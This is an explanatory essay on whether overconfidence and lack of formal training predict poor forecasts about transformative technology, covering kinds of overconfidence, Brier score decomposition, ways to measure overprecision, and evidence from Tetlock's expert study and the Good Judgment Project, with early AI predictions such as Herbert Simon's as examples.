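# Do overconfidence and lack of formal training predict poor forecasts about transformative technology?

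## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Transformative technology is technology that people expect to change the economy or society on a large scale, such as advanced AI, nanotechnology or cheap spaceflight. Many forecasts about it can't be checked for decades, so readers often judge the forecaster instead. Two common complaints about futurists, people publicly known for predictions about technology and society years or decades ahead, are that they sound too sure and that they have no formal training in the subject. Whether either trait goes with worse forecasts is an empirical question, but it stays vague until the terms are defined.

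Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made one of the field's best-known failed forecasts. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", a sentence that later writers often cite to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). He attached no probability to the forecast, and no such machine existed by 1985. Before making it, he and Allen Newell had built two early AI programs, the Logic Theory Machine and the General Problem Solver. *Herbert A. Simon*, a profile from the scientific honour society Sigma Xi, also lists his later Turing Award in computing and Nobel prize in economics. The usual complaint about futurists is instead aimed at people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI, whom critics fault for sounding certain without a degree in the field.

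Simon's sentence is milder in context. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and reprints the paragraph around it. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some rough manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face service, and so would keep doing those jobs. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level machine intelligence in mind. With that caveat, the economic part of the forecast holds up, but the technical part still failed, because a machine able to do any work would also have to be able to operate earth-moving equipment.

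### Kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three of the errors that "too sure of himself" can describe. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is: a student believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is thinking one compares better with others than one does, as when she guesses that she came top and half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right, which shows up as probabilities that are too extreme or ranges that are too narrow. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, their judgments were overprecise.

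A futurist can make any of these errors without the others. Futurists overestimate themselves if they believe that most of their old predictions came true when only half did. They overplace themselves if they claim to forecast better than professors but have no better record. They are overprecise if they repeatedly give five-year windows for inventions that then arrive outside those windows. Speaking forcefully or writing bluntly is not one of these errors, although complaints about overconfidence are often about style.

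Moore and Healy argue that researchers were wrong to treat the three kinds of overconfidence as one. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. In one experiment Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they guess scores close to what they expected beforehand, especially for others. Someone who expected five out of ten but scored two might guess three for herself and four for everybody else. Overprecision is more persistent. When researchers ask for ranges that people are 90% sure of, the ranges contain the right answer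 less than half the time.

Forecasting technology decades ahead is presumably a hard task. If the quiz results carry over, futurists typically overestimate their accuracy but rank themselves too low against others, and a futurist who claims to outdo a whole profession is unusual. The results may well not carry over, since the quiz-takers were judging a test they had just finished. But they do show that a study of one kind of overconfidence cannot replace a study of another. Collins makes the same point about business in *Overconfidence*: most drivers' belief that they are better than average is no evidence that overconfidence led a chief executive into a disastrous merger.

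Simon's flat "will be capable" looks like overprecision, but a single wrong forecast cannot establish that unless the forecaster claimed certainty. Forecasts made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. Muehlhauser quotes two of Simon's contemporaries who gave ranges. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within the century at all, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, said in 1977 that the remaining work would take five to 500 years. Good's range was narrow enough to be proved wrong, while McCarthy's was too wide to be overprecise or to be useful for planning.

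### What "formal training" can mean

The term "formal training" is just as vague. It could mean a credential (a degree or professional qualification in the field the forecast is about), or a working knowledge of that field, with or without the credential. It could also mean forecasting training, which is instruction and practice in making probability forecasts and learning from their scores.

Simon shows that a person can be highly trained in one of these senses but not the others. His doctorate, from 1943, was in political science. According to his autobiographical sketch *Herbert Simon* (1978), his dissertation was on administrative decision-making, he learned his mathematics and logic partly by private study, and he and Newell had the idea of simulating human problem-solving with computer programs in about 1954. By 1960 few people knew more about AI, but he had no degree in computing,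 and the sketch mentions no practice in scored forecasting. If "training" means a credential in the field, Simon has to be counted as self-taught, and his case then supports the claim.

A person can have a credential or forecasting training without much current knowledge of the field. Someone who took a computing degree in 1985 and has sold insurance ever since has a credential in computing, but little current knowledge of it and no forecasting training. A meteorologist who issues rain probabilities every day and sees them scored has forecasting training, but no credential in nanotechnology or current knowledge of it.

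### How to score a forecast

Testing the claim requires a way to measure how good forecasts are. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a stated date, such as a 70% chance that people land on Mars by 2040. Researchers can learn little from grading one forecast, so they score many together and look for two qualities.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a calibration check on a crowd of forecasters. About 20% of the forecasts made at a probability of 0.20 should come true, about 30% of those made at 0.30, and so on. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination. If three in ten of the start-ups on a list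 will survive, giving each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an investor choose between them.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes as capturing both qualities at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better:

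70% on an event that happens: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09; 70% on one that does not: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Simon's "will" scores 1, the worst possible result, if we read it as 100%, and 0.64 if he privately meant 80%. *How to measure metacognition* explains how to split the score into parts, one of which measures calibration.

Futurists seldom state probabilities, so graders usually rely on the hit rate, the share of a person's predictions that they judge to have come true. The hit rate ignores how confident the person was. Suppose two people each make ten predictions and eight of each person's come true, but one said 100% every time and the other 80%. They have the same hit rate, but the first person's Brier score is worse, 0.20 against 0.16, because of overprecision. Hit rates also depend on how graders treat lateness.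 In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the reigning champion in 1997, so the prediction can count as a success only if the grader ignores the deadline.

Both measures give high scores to people who pick easy questions. A weather forecaster in a dry climate, for example, can be right about rain nearly every day. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) working group on forecast verification defines skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast, such as chance, no change or the long-run average. A technology forecaster ought to beat a similar baseline, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". "No change" would have beaten Simon on whether machines would be able to do any work a person can do by 1985. But it would have missed home computers and the web, which one commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*,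 an online discussion of past technology predictions, counts among futurism's most serious omissions.

### What "predict" can mean

Even with the traits and the score fixed, "overconfidence predicts poor forecasts" has three readings, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that people with the trait forecast worse on average. To test this, a researcher needs a group of forecasters who were not selected for their results, some with the trait and some without. She must measure the trait before the outcomes are known and then score everything they predicted. Collins observes that people who tell stories of a downfall through overconfidence rarely measured the overconfidence beforehand, and anyone who infers it from the downfall assumes the link being tested.

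A stronger reading is that each trait still predicts worse forecasts after accounting for the other trait and the difficulty of the questions. Suppose credentialed specialists mostly answer questions about next year, which everybody gets right 80% of the time, while self-taught futurists mostly answer questions about the next thirty years, which everybody gets right 30% of the time. The futurists will have a much worse overall record even though they are exactly as good as the specialists on any given question. Similarly, lacking a degree may appear harmful only because the people without degrees in some sample are also more overprecise. A study can avoid both problems by asking everyone the same questions and comparing people who differ in one trait but match on the other.

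The strongest reading of the claim is that overconfidence and lack of formal training cause worse forecasts. Evidence for this comes from changing one of these traits and measuring whether forecasts improve. Researchers can randomly assign half of a group to forecasting training, or show some forecasters how often the true values fall outside their 90% ranges. They cannot randomly assign doctorates, so causal claims about credentials will always rest on weaker comparisons. A trait may also predict poor forecasts without causing them. If careless people both sound certain and get things wrong, teaching them to sound less certain will not make them more careful.

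The first reading is enough for a reader deciding how far to trust a stranger's forecast. If she already knows something about the person and the question, the second is more useful. Only someone deciding whether to take a degree or a forecasting course needs the third.

### Why famous failures are not enough

A list of confident predictions that failed, which is the evidence people usually offer, can't show whether confident forecasters do worse than cautious ones, because it doesn't give either group's failure rate. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI predictions, is typical of this evidence. It quotes the single sentence, gives 1985 as the due date and explains why the forecast counts as incorrect. Suppose a list names thirty confident forecasters who were wrong and omits seventy who were right. Confidence would go with better forecasts if fifty out of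 a hundred cautious forecasters failed on the same questions, but with worse ones if only ten did.

The usual account leaves out Simon's successes. In a 1960 paper, Simon described the business corporation of 1985, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the paper's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Simon (1966), in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, also predicted that average income would be $14,000 a year in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Anyone scoring him would have to count those figures too, after settling what the letter leaves unclear, such as whether he was allowing for inflation.

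The comparison group is harder to find. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, knew the field as well as Simon did and wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no credential in computing, and Muehlhauser finds his 1965 attack on the AI methods of the day largely correct. Comparing Dreyfus with Simon would make outsiders look wise, but it would repeat the mistake of choosing cases by their outcome. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence is closer to a proper comparison group. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and were wrong, while the rest gave longer dates. All of them had subject knowledge, so having or lacking it cannot explain why they disagreed. The survey also cannot show whether the more confident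 did worse, since the organisers do not seem to have asked how confident anyone was.

Larger collections are also skewed. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of a single interview series. He suspects that early sceptics had less reason to publish dates. Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up".

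## How can overconfidence be measured separately from accuracy?

To test whether overconfidence predicts poor forecasts, a researcher has to measure it using something other than the forecasts she is scoring. Suppose she collects probability forecasts from a fair sample of futurists, including the cautious ones whom lists of famous failures leave out. If she uses the results of those forecasts to identify who was overprecise, she will learn almost nothing from finding that the overprecise futurists had worse Brier scores, because overprecision worsens a Brier score by definition.

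### How overprecision enters the Brier score

Allan Murphy, who worked on checking weather forecasts, split the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty of the events.

To calculate the parts, a grader groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all events. Both averages are weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share. It depends only on the events and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them happen.

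Suppose forecaster A answers a set of questions on which the events happen half the time. A says 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, but the events in those groups happen 70% and 30% of the time. A's calibration error is 0.04, the average of (0.90 − 0.70)² and (0.10 − 0.30)². Discrimination is also 0.04, because each group's rate differs from the overall 50% by 0.20, and 0.20² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25. Forecasters B and D divide the same questions into the same two groups as A but state different probabilities, while forecaster C says 50% every time.

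| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | How often the events happen | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Unlike C, A can tell more likely events from less likely ones, but overconfidence cancels the whole benefit to A's score. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets calibration error as how much a forecaster's score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency at which such events happened. That replacement turns A into B and improves the score from 0.25 to 0.21. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than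 always stating the average, which is the difference between B and C.

Somebody who knew A's habits could correct his forecasts by reading "90%" as 70%, but nobody could correct C's this way. Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical adjustment can, in principle, always repair the calibration of weather forecasts but can't supply discrimination.

The comparison between A and B also shows the circularity. When two people discriminate equally well on the same events, the one with the larger calibration error must have the worse Brier score. Only data can show whether overprecise people also discriminate worse. They might know less than cautious people, or so much more that it makes up for their overprecision.

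Changing the scoring rule does not separate overconfidence from accuracy. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that all such rules split into components in a similar way, and that calibration directly affects the score. Hit rates can make the problem worse. If a grader reads every flat "will" as a claim of 100%, measured overconfidence equals the share of forecasts that were wrong, so a futurist with a 40% hit rate is overconfident by 60 percentage points and one with a 70% hit rate by 30.

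A researcher might try to escape by comparing calibration error with discrimination instead of with the whole score. This works only in part. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that good calibration tends to go with weak discrimination, and that of two forecasters with equal Brier scores neither can be better at both. A and C are such a pair. (Merkle and Hartman add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", as some tournaments do, which doubles every figure. On that scale A scores 0.50.)

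Murphy's formula also assumes that all the questions concern the same kind of event, such as rain on a given day. Futurists' questions concern different kinds of events, so the way they are worded can change the discrimination score. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to every item on a list and 90% of them happen. Her discrimination is zero and her Brier score is 0.09. If half of the questions are reworded from "Will there be a Moon base by 2040?" to "Will there be no Moon base by 2040?", her 90% becomes 10% on those. Her Brier score is still 0.09, but her discrimination rises to 0.16, although she knows no more than before. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by averaging the results over the different ways of labelling the outcomes.

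A short record can make calibration error look much larger than it is. If a futurist states ten different probabilities for ten events, each group contains a single event, so the share of events that occurred in each group is either 0% or 100%. The formula then counts her entire Brier score as calibration error, however well calibrated she is. Rounding the probabilities into a few wide groups reduces the problem. But *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* explains that any limited record exaggerates how much recalibration could improve the forecasts.

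### Underconfidence and justified certainty

Calibration error squares the gap between the stated probability and how often the events happen, so it penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. D, who says 60% for events that happen 70% of the time, has a calibration error of 0.01, and so would someone who said 80%. A study that compares "confident" with "cautious" forecasters may therefore find that the cautious ones do worse, simply because their forecasts were less confident than their knowledge justified.

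Underconfidence can hurt a forecaster's score more than overconfidence if the forecaster knows a lot, but less if the forecaster knows little. For someone who can sort events into groups that happen 70% and 30% of the time, saying 50% for everything worsens the score by 0.04, while saying 100% and 0% worsens it by 0.09. The resulting score of 0.30 is worse than C's. For someone whose groups happen 90% and 10% of the time, saying 50% for everything worsens the score by 0.16, while saying 100% and 0% worsens it by only 0.01.

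High confidence is not overconfidence when outcomes support it. If a forecaster says 99% on half of the questions and 1% on the others, and the events happen 99% and 1% of the time, her calibration error is zero and her Brier score is about 0.01. If she had said 90% and 10% instead, her Brier score would have worsened to about 0.018. A hundred well-calibrated forecasts at 99% should produce about one failure, so ten forecasts give little evidence of whether her confidence is justified.

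Poor calibration doesn't prove that a person is irrational. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2021) asks when researchers may infer irrational overconfidence from, say, finding that only 60% of the opinions people hold with 80% confidence are true. One reason for caution is that calibration varies with the difficulty of the questions. People overestimate their quiz scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, and Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern note in an essay on overprecision that the same pattern appears when people rate their confidence in each answer. The same futurist could therefore look overconfident on thirty-year forecasts and underconfident on one-year forecasts.

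### Measures taken outside the forecasts

One way to measure overconfidence separately from forecasting accuracy is to give forecasters an unrelated general-knowledge quiz beforehand. They state how sure they are of each answer, and the researcher compares their confidence with their scores. If the people who were overconfident on the quiz later forecast technology badly, the link can't come from using the same forecasts to calculate both measures.

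In most overconfidence quizzes, people rate their confidence one question at a time. Moore and Healy describe a 1977 experiment in which people chose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then gave their chance of being right, from 50% to 100%. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy. But someone who is 95% sure on average and right 75% of the time has both overestimated her performance and been too sure of her answers, so this method can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation used it. Asking about the score on the whole quiz helps, because someone who is certain she got only two answers right when she got five is overprecise but underestimates her performance.

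A quiz-based measure of overconfidence also depends on knowledge, so using it to predict forecasting accuracy is still partly circular. Suppose two people each guess that they scored seven out of ten, but one scored six and the other three. They were equally confident, yet one is overconfident by one point and the other by four. If the low scorer later forecasts badly, ignorance may be the explanation. A researcher can compare people with equal scores, or use a test on which knowledge matters less. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, built the Generalized Overconfidence Task for this purpose, since the usual measures all depend on how well people do at a particular task. Participants try to identify objects in fuzzy images. The test is so hard that scores presumably vary little, so most of the differences in measured overconfidence come from confidence.

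An earlier quiz is useful only if people who are overconfident at one task tend to be overconfident at others, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found some stability across subjects and over time, but different measures of overprecision agreed poorly about who was overprecise. A 2024 poster by Li and colleagues, whose tasks included forecasting baseball, solving abstract puzzles and guessing weights, reports that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from one task to another. By contrast, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, analysed many measures together and found a stable trait that they call "core overconfidence".

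The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because Lawson and colleagues also accept that single measures of overconfidence usually correlate only modestly with each other. On either account, one quiz is a weak measure of a person's general overconfidence, so a study that used a single quiz and found no link with forecasting could have missed a real one.

Self-ranking is quicker to collect. Before any results come in, each forecaster estimates what share of the other participants she will beat. This estimate alone shows only confidence, since the best of a hundred forecasters is too modest if she expects to beat eighty of the others. To measure overplacement, the researcher has to compare the estimate with the forecaster's actual rank. If that rank comes from the forecasts under study, a bad result automatically raises the measured overconfidence. Using a rank from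 an earlier round avoids this.

Self-ranking is also a poor measure of overprecision. People tend to rank themselves too low at hard tasks, so a futurist could consider himself a below-average forecaster and still give a range of dates for fusion power that is far too narrow.

Researchers can measure overprecision more directly by asking people for a low and a high value for each of a series of quantities, then counting how many of these ranges contain the truth. The quantities should differ from those in the scored forecasts, so that overprecision and accuracy are not calculated from the same answers. A research summary quoted in *Overconfident Pessimism*, an online essay about scientists' predictions, reports that ranges people are 80% sure of typically contain the truth only 30% to 40% of the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, used questions such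 as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight and found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

Soll and Klayman also asked for each limit in a separate question. People named a low value that they were 90% sure the truth exceeded and a high value that they were 90% sure it fell below. Together the two limits enclose an 80% range, so in theory the answers should match those from the usual method. In practice, the separate questions made people think of reasons for both a low value and a high one. The ranges became wider and better centred, and nearly 60% of them contained the truth. *How To Survey Confidence* describes another procedure, in which people give a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, and only then their confidence in the range. With this procedure, 68.1% of 80% ranges contained the truth.

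So part of the overprecision in such studies comes from the question. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people treat a request for a 90% range like a question in ordinary conversation, where they give up some accuracy to be informative. People answer "around ten", for example, when someone asks how many guests are coming. In one study, people who had given ten 90% ranges then estimated that only about six of them were right. In another, 99% ranges were no wider than 75% ranges. If Dorst and Mandelkern are correct, a low hit rate partly reflects a preference for informative answers. That may excuse the forecaster, but a "90%" range that contains the true value half the time still misleads a reader who plans around it.

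Hit rates have two further problems. Dorst notes in a reply to a reader that they can be gamed, since anyone can score 90% by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and one absurd one. Hit rates also combine the effects of knowledge and range width. In a paper also titled *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked both information technology professionals and students about the IT industry and the students' university. People answering on their own subject gave ranges that were closer to the truth but also narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices had about the same hit rate, even though the experts' ranges were more informative.

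Personality scales don't depend on accuracy, since their questions have no right answers, but for the same reason they can't show overconfidence. The reference-work entry *Overconfidence* names the Life Orientation Test as the most widely used measure of optimism. It distinguishes both optimism and confidence from overconfidence, which needs a standard to exceed. An optimist may have good grounds for optimism. Bold behaviour is also a poor substitute for a measure of overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* observes that young people who make risky choices may be more willing to take risks, without misjudging them. Likewise, a futurist who invests his savings in a rocket company may believe that it will probably fail.

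If a futurist is dead, or never took a quiz or stated a range, researchers often have only their writing to go on. They can ask raters to judge how sure each passage sounds, without telling the raters who wrote it or what happened afterwards. Of these measures, this one is closest to the common complaint that futurists sound too sure, but tone doesn't reliably show what probability a writer had in mind. A writer may use "will" for something he thinks is 70% likely, or "it seems likely" for something he is nearly certain of. Editors and the conventions of popular books also affect tone.

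Raters may also underestimate how confident sceptics are. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that a confident prediction that something will *not* come soon can pass for scientific caution. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", eighteen years before a reactor first generated electricity. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

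Rating how confident a forecast sounds, however accurately, doesn't show whether that confidence was justified. *Overconfident Pessimism* first described living scientists as overconfident because they agreed that the future is very hard to predict, yet stated flatly that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. A later correction withdrew this claim on the grounds that nobody could establish it without knowing how the scientists' other predictions had turned out.

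## Do more confident forecasters do worse when forecasts are scored?

In scored studies of political forecasting, overconfidence is associated with somewhat worse forecasts, but the link is weaker than the usual complaint about futurists implies. Experts who explained events by one big idea did worse than experts who drew on many, and forecasters who claimed certainty were wrong about one time in six. But when researchers measured overconfidence or a similar trait before the forecasting began, it predicted accuracy only weakly, and much less well than forecasters' earlier scores did.

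### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts included professors, journalists, Marxists and free-marketeers, according to an author profile on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to the blog review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The profile gives a total of 82,361 predictions, but other accounts give about 28,000. The larger number probably counts the probability of each outcome separately, since questions had three possible outcomes and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

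One typical question asked whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. Another asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Experts spread ten points over the three outcomes, so seven points meant 70%. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead, and the experts answered some inside their own field and some outside it. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared the experts with several mechanical forecasts. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the results on a scale where higher is better:

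| Forecaster or baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data (autoregressive distributed lag models) | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes (experts who draw on many ideas) | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Frequency of each outcome over the whole period, including the forecast years | 0.00 |
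| Equal probability for every outcome ("chimps") | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs (experts who apply one big idea) | −0.025 |
| Frequency of each outcome in the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

As a group, the experts did slightly better than someone who gave every outcome one chance in three, and worse than a rule that extended each case's trend. The best human forecasters could predict about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average. The experts look skilled when compared with recent frequencies, but not when compared with trend extrapolation.

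Equal probabilities are also harder to beat than they sound. The blog review reports an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that hard questions and a short list of sensible answers helped the "chimps". If the options had included growth of a million per cent, the experts would have ruled it out, while the chimps would have given it the same probability as every other option.

The experts clearly beat undergraduates, which popular accounts seldom mention. Students at Berkeley stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, and the review calls their performance "truly woeful". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that reviewers of Tetlock's book often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the study did not show them to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. The experts did struggle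 to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates (how often such things usually happen) on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

Among the experts, education, years of experience, an academic job and access to classified information had no statistically significant relation to accuracy. But most of the experts had a doctorate, so the study had little chance of detecting any effect of a doctorate on accuracy. The undergraduates come closest to an untrained group, although they differed from the experts in age and experience as well as in training.

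### Hedgehogs, foxes and overconfidence

Style of thinking did separate good experts from bad ones. Tetlock described experts as hedgehogs or foxes, labels he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs tend to explain events with one big idea, such as free markets or a coming environmental collapse. Foxes combine ideas from several sources, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. After a surprising outcome, foxes moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given their earlier answers, while hedgehogs moved theirs by 19%.

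Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, so making the hedgehogs' extreme probabilities more moderate would have closed only part of the gap between the two groups.

Experts who rely on one big idea also tend to be overconfident. Tetlock reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37). The correlation r is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, and its square gives the share of variation they have in common, here about 14%. Balanced thinkers were also less prominent in the media (r = .28, or about 8%), and better-known experts forecast slightly worse. The balance of an expert's arguments is measured separately from his results, so these correlations avoid the circularity of judging overconfidence by failure. But they don't directly show how much worse confident-sounding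 experts forecast.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that events to which his experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. A gap of that size adds 0.04 to a Brier score. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that overconfidence in Tetlock's study averaged 12%. It exceeded 20% when experts made long-term forecasts in their own field, but was about 3% for short-term forecasts outside it. This suggests that specialists forecasting the distant future of their own subject may be more overconfident than self-taught outsiders.

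Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse, perhaps because they used their knowledge mainly to find more support for their big idea. Political extremism made little difference among foxes, but extremist hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones.

Some hedgehogs defended their forecasts by saying that they had nearly come true, or that warning of a danger that never arrived was the right mistake to make. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for such excuses, but the gap remained. Other hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a period to show the great trends they had identified. But according to the review, the hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so only a few of them could be right. That is a good reason not to trust hedgehogs as a class, though a few may still have been right about the long run, and five-year questions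 cannot identify them.

### Calibration in the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no practice with probability scales and little prompt feedback, which may partly explain their overconfidence. Conditions were better in a later tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services. Five research teams forecast the same political and economic events. The questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

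Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, could revise their probabilities at any time, and saw their Brier scores as questions closed. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and some to a short course in probability, and both improved their results.

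Moore and colleagues studied 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these people made over three years. They defined confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome she thought most likely. Confidence averaged 65.4%, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so the forecasters were overconfident by only about two percentage points.

Overconfidence was greatest among the most extreme forecasts. People said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and they were right 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so certain forecasts were less reliable than these, though more reliable than the average forecast. Saying 84% instead of 100% would have improved the Brier score of the certain forecasts from 0.16 to about 0.13. Extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened.

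Participants also rated their expertise on every question they answered, and these ratings were not strongly related to calibration or accuracy. In the second year, they placed themselves in one of five equal groups, from least expert (1) to most expert (5), compared with others answering the same question. Correct placements would average 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. Participants were slightly overconfident in their forecasts, yet they ranked themselves too low compared with others, as people tend to do on hard quizzes.

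Forecasters with three years in the tournament were still overconfident, and were about as well calibrated as those with one. Even people who worked alone and did not take the course were only about 4% overconfident over the three years. Moore and colleagues suspect that clear scoring and regular feedback helped, although their experiment did not test them separately.

### Traits measured before the forecasts

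Moore and colleagues calculated confidence and accuracy from the same forecasts, so their averages can't show whether people who were confident beforehand went on to do worse. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to showing this, because the researchers tested participants before each forecasting season. Their analysis covers 743 people who took part in the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 64% had some postgraduate training. The researchers compared each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question, so that nobody gained from easy questions.

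The table shows how each trait correlates with accuracy. The original uses Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts. The signs are reversed here, so a positive number means that forecasters with more of the trait tended to be more accurate.

| Trait or habit | When researchers measured it | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting patterns in a puzzle test | Before the season | .23 |
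| Political knowledge (one quiz each year) | Before the season | .18 and .20 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | Before the season | .15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Before the season | .10 |
| Need for closure (wanting firm conclusions quickly) | Before the season | −.03 |
| Describing oneself as a hedgehog | Before the season | −.09 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | During the season | .30 |
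| Number of forecasts per question | During the season | .49 |

None of these traits is overconfidence itself, but the hedgehog rating and need for closure are closely related to it. As in Tetlock's earlier result, hedgehogs tended to be less accurate, but the rating accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues did not count this correlation as statistically significant, although they did count the one for open-mindedness, which is hardly larger. The correlation may be weak partly because the rating came from a single question asking people which animal they resembled. Another possible reason is that people who volunteer to have hundreds of forecasts scored probably include few committed hedgehogs.

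Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of .31 with accuracy, which leaves about 90% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters unexplained. Forecasters' habits during the tournament predicted accuracy better, especially how often they revised their forecasts. Frequent revisers did better partly because they used newer information, and when Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of revising disappeared. So frequent revision can't help a futurist who publishes predictions only once in a book.

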